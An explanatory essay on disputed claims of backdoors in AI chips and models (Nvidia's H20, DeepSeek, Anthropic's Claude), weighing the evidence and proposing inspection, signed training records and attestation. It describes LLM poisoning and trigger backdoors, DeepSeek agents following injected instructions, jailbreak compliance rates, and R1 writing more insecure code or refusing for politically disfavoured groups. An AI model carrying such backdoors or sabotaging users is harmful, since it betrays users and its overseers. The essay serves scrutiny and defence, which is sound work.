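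The regulator gave two reasons, quoted by TRT World: US lawmakers had called for exported chips to include tracking, and American AI experts had supposedly revealed that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature. The regulator did not name the experts or describe a specific flaw in the H20. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* notes that a summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law. But Chinese officials later urged companies to avoid the chip, so the accusation could cost Nvidia sales without being proven.

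In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Nvidia denied that its chips contain backdoors or a kill switch, meaning a way to disable them remotely, and argued that governments should not require one. It compared the idea to the Clipper chip, a failed American scheme from the 1990s for decrypting phone calls.

China's suspicion about tracking rested on a real proposal to check the location of exported chips. US export controls are hard to enforce because smugglers can move chips after a legal sale, and CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* describes location checks as a key proposal to strengthen enforcement. The Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025, would require these checks for advanced chips sent abroad.

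One method of checking a chip's location relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with its secret key, and the server times the exchange. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore. A reply within 10 milliseconds would show that the chip was no more than 1,000 kilometres away. A slow reply is ambiguous, because a congested network also causes delays. The check doesn't require any way to turn off the chip or read its data.

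The Chip Security Act might not require changes to the chip. Under the version that a House committee passed in March 2026, the Commerce Department could choose periodic on-site inspections instead (Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*).

The industry has given mixed accounts of whether the tracking is feasible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said to him, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to a summary of the interview in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to the magazine. If Foster is right, the accused company's side also had a motive to mislead the public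 by understating what its chips could do.

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require foreign companies that rent out its chips to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers verify where their chips are. The tool already covers more than 100,000 chips. The negotiated text of the annual US defence bill, released on 8 December, included the Chip Security Act, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). Congress had not yet voted on the bill.

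China was therefore right that American chips might soon be easy to track. But a publicly debated law doesn't show that the H20 contained a hidden switch in 2025. China's worry about remote shutdown may become more reasonable, because Foster plans another bill that would require a licence to operate an advanced AI chip. A chip that stopped working when its licence expired would have something very like the kill switch that Nvidia opposes.

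### The United States and DeepSeek

DeepSeek is a Chinese company that offers a chatbot and publishes the weights of its models. In June 2025, an unnamed US official told Reuters that DeepSeek was helping China's military and intelligence services. The Chinese government says it has never required companies to collect data illegally, and DeepSeek has rarely answered such claims in public. Its privacy policy says that it stores users' data in China, where the National Intelligence Law applies.

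Claims about the models themselves are better supported. In September 2025, NIST's AI centre compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were, on average, 12 times as likely as those running on the American models to follow malicious instructions an attacker had inserted into their task. With a common jailbreak, that DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

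These differences are large, but they don't show sabotage. DeepSeek may have spent less on safety training than its American competitors, who had been working to prevent jailbreaks for years. The weaknesses also make poor spying tools, because the NSA could exploit them as easily as Chinese intelligence could. NIST measured how secure the models were, which is useful to a buyer whatever caused the weaknesses. The US commerce secretary, whose department includes NIST, used the results to argue against relying on foreign AI.

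CrowdStrike, an American security company, reported more suspicious behavior in DeepSeek's R1 model in November 2025. When requests had no political content, 19% of the programs R1 wrote had a serious vulnerability. The figure rose to 27.2% when the request described an industrial control system in Tibet. The model also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a religious movement that China bans, sometimes after planning a full answer in its written reasoning. CrowdStrike ran a downloaded copy, so filters in DeepSeek's app could not have caused these results.

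CrowdStrike itself thought it unlikely that Tibet was a trigger for deliberate sabotage. Chinese rules require chatbots to uphold official values, and training a model to respond negatively to certain groups may have made it write worse code for them. Researchers have seen similar side effects in other models, where training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to bad behaviour in other areas. The training data may also contain worse code related to these subjects.

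The pattern would make a strange backdoor, because a Tibetan organisation that asked for 100 programs would get about 27 with serious flaws instead of 19, and Chinese hackers would still have to find the flaws. A saboteur might accept such a weak effect because it is easy to deny. Researchers could test the innocent explanation by giving another model similar political training and seeing whether its code gets worse in the same way. Anyone can repeat CrowdStrike's experiment, because R1's weights are public. As of late 2026, nobody had publicly shown that DeepSeek created any of these weaknesses on purpose.

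### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon accused Anthropic, an American company, of being a potential saboteur. US defence agencies had used its model, Claude, since 2024 under contracts that barred its use for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon wanted Claude to be available "for all lawful uses", but Anthropic refused to drop the two restrictions. In March 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, designated the company a supply-chain risk. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) details the evidence.

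The case for the designation was based on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official. Michael argued that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" Claude or change its behaviour during military operations. He also warned that Claude could get worse as Anthropic added data, and that the department would be running a "black box" that might contain "hidden biases or backdoors".

Anthropic answered that it has no access to the model once the Pentagon or a contractor has installed it, and can't see the prompts, change the weights or shut the model down. Installed weights don't change on their own, and Anthropic can't patch them like ordinary software, so it has to supply a whole new model. The Pentagon and the companies that host the model test each new version before approving it. In April 2026, Anthropic told an appeals court that it had no "kill switch", according to Axios' *Anthropic*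 (2026).

The government offered no evidence against this account. It later backed away from the claim about continuing access and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. Its remaining argument was that it could no longer trust Anthropic, partly because the company had criticised the department in the press.

On 27 August 2026 Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost all its claims. She found that officials had wanted to make a public example of the company, and that their behaviour didn't fit a real fear of sabotage. Shortly before the designation, Hegseth had threatened to use an emergency law to force Anthropic to keep supplying Claude. The day after the designation, Michael emailed Anthropic's chief executive that he thought they were "very close" in their contract negotiations.

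A month later Anthropic lost a related case. It had to sue twice because the Pentagon had relied on two laws, as Lawfare explains. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026)). The majority held that the department "had ample support for its conclusion" that using Claude posed a national security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). CCIA, a trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, called the decision "troubling" (CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026)). In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's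 *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

These rulings are about whether officials acted lawfully. A court can let a department act on a risk without finding that any sabotage occurred, so the appeals decision is not evidence that Claude has a backdoor.

Anthropic has strong evidence against the claim that it could interfere with an installed model, but weaker evidence about what it could have done before delivery. If a developer planted a backdoor before delivery, a trigger could activate it without any connection to the company, and the Pentagon's tests might well miss it. The same risk applies to every supplier of closed models, and nothing in the public record suggests that Anthropic has planted a backdoor.

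### Why the claims are so hard to check

Intent is the hardest thing to establish. In February 2014, Apple fixed a flaw in its encryption code that let attackers impersonate secure websites. A duplicated line had made the program skip a check. The duplication could have been a typing mistake or careful sabotage.

In 2003, Linux developers found two new lines of code that would have let an ordinary user take full control of a computer. One line had a single equals sign where a programmer would normally type two, which could have passed for a typing mistake. Developers caught the attempt because somebody had added the lines to one copy of the code without the normal approval.

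An AI model has no suspicious line of this kind, and the same bad behavior could come from poisoned examples, carelessly chosen data or an accident. To establish intent, investigators would need records of who chose the data and why, or testimony from someone involved.

Many accusations also treat what a company could do as evidence of what it has done. Nvidia could build a kill switch, and Anthropic could train a backdoor into Claude. Those capabilities give a cautious government good reason to look for a second supplier, but innocent companies have them too.

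The best evidence may be secret. In February 2020, US officials told the *Wall Street Journal* that Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, could secretly get into mobile networks through interfaces meant for the police. They said they had shared the details with allies, but they did not publish them, and Huawei denied the claim. An agency may have good reasons to protect a source, but outsiders still can't tell whether its secret evidence supports the claim.

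Accusers usually stand to gain something as well. China wants its companies to buy Chinese chips, American officials want the world to use American AI, and CrowdStrike sells security products. Their accusations may still be true, but they are weaker evidence than they would be from someone with nothing to gain. CrowdStrike's refusal to allege sabotage adds to its credibility.

Denials are also weak evidence, partly because the law may forbid a company to tell the truth. In 2008 Yahoo fought a US surveillance order in a secret court and lost. The government had threatened to fine it $250,000 a day, but the public could not read the details until 2014. A company's leaders may also sincerely deny a backdoor they don't know about. Most of Crypto AG's staff, for example, didn't know that the CIA owned the firm.

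A company can change a closed model between tests, and some companies switch users between models without saying so. If a researcher finds suspicious behaviour that later disappears, the company may have removed a backdoor, fixed a bug or just updated the product.

Even with the training data, a sceptic couldn't expect to reproduce a model's exact weights. Chips round off numbers as they calculate, so the order of the calculation affects the answer. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, −1,000 and 0.4. If it adds them from left to right, it gets 0.4. If it adds the last two first, it rounds −999.6 to −1,000 and ends up with zero. Large training runs divide the work among thousands of chips, and the order of the calculations can vary slightly each time. These tiny differences grow over months of training, so different weights from a second run would not show that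 anybody had tampered with the original. A second run might also cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

### How much should weak evidence change your mind?

A typical test or accusation should count for little, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 models like the suspected one have a backdoor, so the starting probability is 5%.

A test that catches one backdoor in ten and never raises a false alarm would catch five of the 50 backdoored models. The other 995 models would pass, including 45 with backdoors. A clean result would therefore lower the probability of a backdoor from 5% to about 4.5%.

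Suppose instead that a rival government accuses half of the companies whose models have backdoors, and 30% of those whose models don't. It would accuse 25 guilty companies and 285 innocent ones. Only 25 of the 310 accusations would be true, so an accusation would raise the probability that a company's model has a backdoor from 5% to about 8%.

The table adds a few other kinds of evidence, each starting again from 5%.

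| Evidence | Chance of seeing it if there is a backdoor | Chance of seeing it if there isn't | Probability of a backdoor afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company denies it | 99% | 100% | 4.95% |
| Clean result from a weak test | 90% | 100% | 4.5% |
| Clean result from a strong test | 10% | 100% | 0.5% |
| Accusation by a rival government | 50% | 30% | 8% |
| Convincing leaked document | 20% | 0.1% | 91% |

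The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between the two middle columns. The leaked document is strong evidence because one would almost never appear if there were no backdoor, even though most real backdoors would never produce a leak. For an accusation to count as much, the accuser would have to accuse innocent companies about as rarely as such a document would appear without a backdoor.

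Adding more weak evidence helps only if each piece is independent. Sixteen independent tests of the one-in-ten kind would bring the probability below 1%, but 16 runs of a scanner that looks only for fixed phrases could all miss the same backdoor. An independent accusation from a second government would raise the probability from 8% to about 13%, but it should stay at 8% if the second government were only repeating the first one's claim.

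The starting figure also matters a lot, and nobody knows what it should be. Someone who began at 50% would move to 47% after the weak test and 63% after the accusation. Two people with different starting figures could agree about the evidence and still disagree about whether to buy the product.

### What settled earlier claims, and what didn't

Leaked internal documents did the most to settle the Crypto AG case, where the CIA's own history described the operation. In other cases, researchers found strong evidence by examining the products themselves. Some obtained the GEA-1 phone cipher and showed that its weakness was very unlikely to be an accident, and others showed that someone had replaced a constant in Juniper's firewalls. Both groups had a fixed object to study, and anyone with the right skills could check their work. But reverse engineering did not show who had changed Juniper's code.

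The most thorough official inspection of a suspected product had a much less clear result. In 2010 Britain and Huawei opened a centre in Banbury where security-cleared staff examined the company's telecoms equipment, including its source code. Huawei paid for it, and British officials supervised it through an oversight board.

The inspectors found many defects. Their 2019 report described one product that contained 70 full copies of the OpenSSL library, in four different versions, so a newly discovered flaw would have been hard to fix in every copy. The NCSC said it did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused the defects, but an intelligence agency or anyone else could still have exploited them.

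The inspectors also struggled to show that the code they were reviewing matched the software on the equipment. Programmers write source code, and another program translates it into the form that a machine runs. An inspector can check for a match by repeating the translation and comparing the result with the software on the equipment. Huawei's process was so complicated that this generally didn't work. The board could therefore offer only limited assurance about equipment already in British networks.

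In July 2020 Britain decided to remove Huawei from its 5G networks by the end of 2027. The immediate cause was American sanctions that cut the company off from its usual chip suppliers, after which the NCSC thought it could no longer manage the risk. Ten years of inspection had shown that Huawei's engineering was poor, but had not publicly identified a deliberate backdoor or ruled one out.

A hardware accusation has also gone unresolved for years. In October 2018 *Bloomberg Businessweek* reported that Chinese military operatives had added tiny spy chips to server circuit boards made for Supermicro, an American company. It cited 17 unnamed sources and said the operation had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. Apple, Amazon and Supermicro issued unusually detailed denials, and the US and British governments said they had no reason to doubt those from Apple and Amazon. An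 investigation firm hired by Supermicro found no malicious hardware. Bloomberg stood by its reporting and published a longer version in 2021.

An altered circuit board would have been strong evidence for the story because other laboratories could have examined it, but nobody has publicly produced one. That counts heavily against Bloomberg's original version, since so many companies supposedly had the boards and so many researchers would have wanted to find one. It counts less against a much smaller operation, in which the targets might have given every altered board to investigators. Outsiders also can't tell how many of the seventeen sources had seen a chip themselves and how many had heard about it from the same few people.

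### Better checks for AI

Governments and companies could make future claims about AI easier to settle by giving inspectors more access, keeping better records and proving which model is running, though these measures would not catch every problem.

Outside inspectors could examine a model's weights, its training data and saved copies from different stages of training. They could then look for when a suspicious behaviour appeared and check which data the model had just learned from. This would have helped with the DeepSeek claim, because outsiders could use the published weights to reproduce the insecure code but not to trace its cause.

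The volume of training data makes poisoned documents hard to find. Suppose someone has hidden 250 of them among a billion. Inspectors who read a random million would have a 22% chance of coming across even one, and they might not recognise it. They would do better to start with a suspicious behaviour in the model and search for related documents.

Choosing the inspectors is also difficult. They would learn enough about a model to prepare attacks on it, so a Chinese company would be very unlikely to accept inspectors from the NSA, and an American company would be very unlikely to accept them from China's Ministry of State Security. A laboratory in a country that both sides trusted could do the work on the developer's premises, using computers that prevented it from copying the weights. But it would be an obvious target for spies. Judging by Banbury, the inspection could also take years, and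 the developer would have replaced the model by then.

**Signed training records** would help show who did what. During training, a developer would record and sign a cryptographic fingerprint of the training code, each batch of data and each saved copy of the weights. If somebody outside the company held a copy of the record, later changes to it would be easy to detect. An inspector could also pick one stage of training, repeat it from the saved weights and check whether the result came close to the next saved copy. Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed a version of this, called proof-of-learning, in 2021.

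An inspector who repeats recorded stages to check them has to accept small differences, because rounding errors prevent an exact match, and later researchers found ways to pass such checks with forged records. Random checks are also likely to miss rare tampering. If someone tampered with one stage out of 1,000, an inspector who repeated 50 at random would have a 5% chance of including that stage.

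A signed record also can't show that the data was harmless. If an employee openly added poisoned documents to the training set, the developer would record and sign them. But investigators who later found the poisoned documents could see when they were added and from whose account. The missing approval exposed the Linux attempt in much the same way. AI companies could probably keep records like these at modest cost.

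Inspectors also need to know that the model they examined is the one people are using, which was the problem at Banbury. They can check this easily when the customer holds the model. The Pentagon could compute a fingerprint of Claude's weights on delivery and again a year later, and a match would show that nobody had altered them. This comparison could settle Michael's claim about tampering after installation without the Pentagon having to trust Anthropic, but it could not settle his claim about backdoors.

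For a chatbot on a company's servers, evidence of what it is running would have to come from the hardware. Some chips can measure the software and weights they load and sign the result with a key the manufacturer built in. A user's device can compare the signed measurement with a published fingerprint before sending any data. Apple introduced such a system in 2024 for AI requests from its phones, and it publishes the server software so researchers can examine it. For a chatbot, the measurement should cover the weights, the system prompt, the safety filters and the program that stores conversations.

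The user then has to trust the chip. A Chinese company that suspects Nvidia of hiding a kill switch has little reason to believe a certificate signed by an Nvidia chip. Cryptographers are working on an alternative that needs no trusted chip, in which the server sends a mathematical proof that a particular model produced the answer. In 2024 a research team reported producing such a proof for a model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes, which was impressive mathematically but far too slow for a conversation. A company could still use the method for occasional spot checks, if users chose which answers to check after receiving them.
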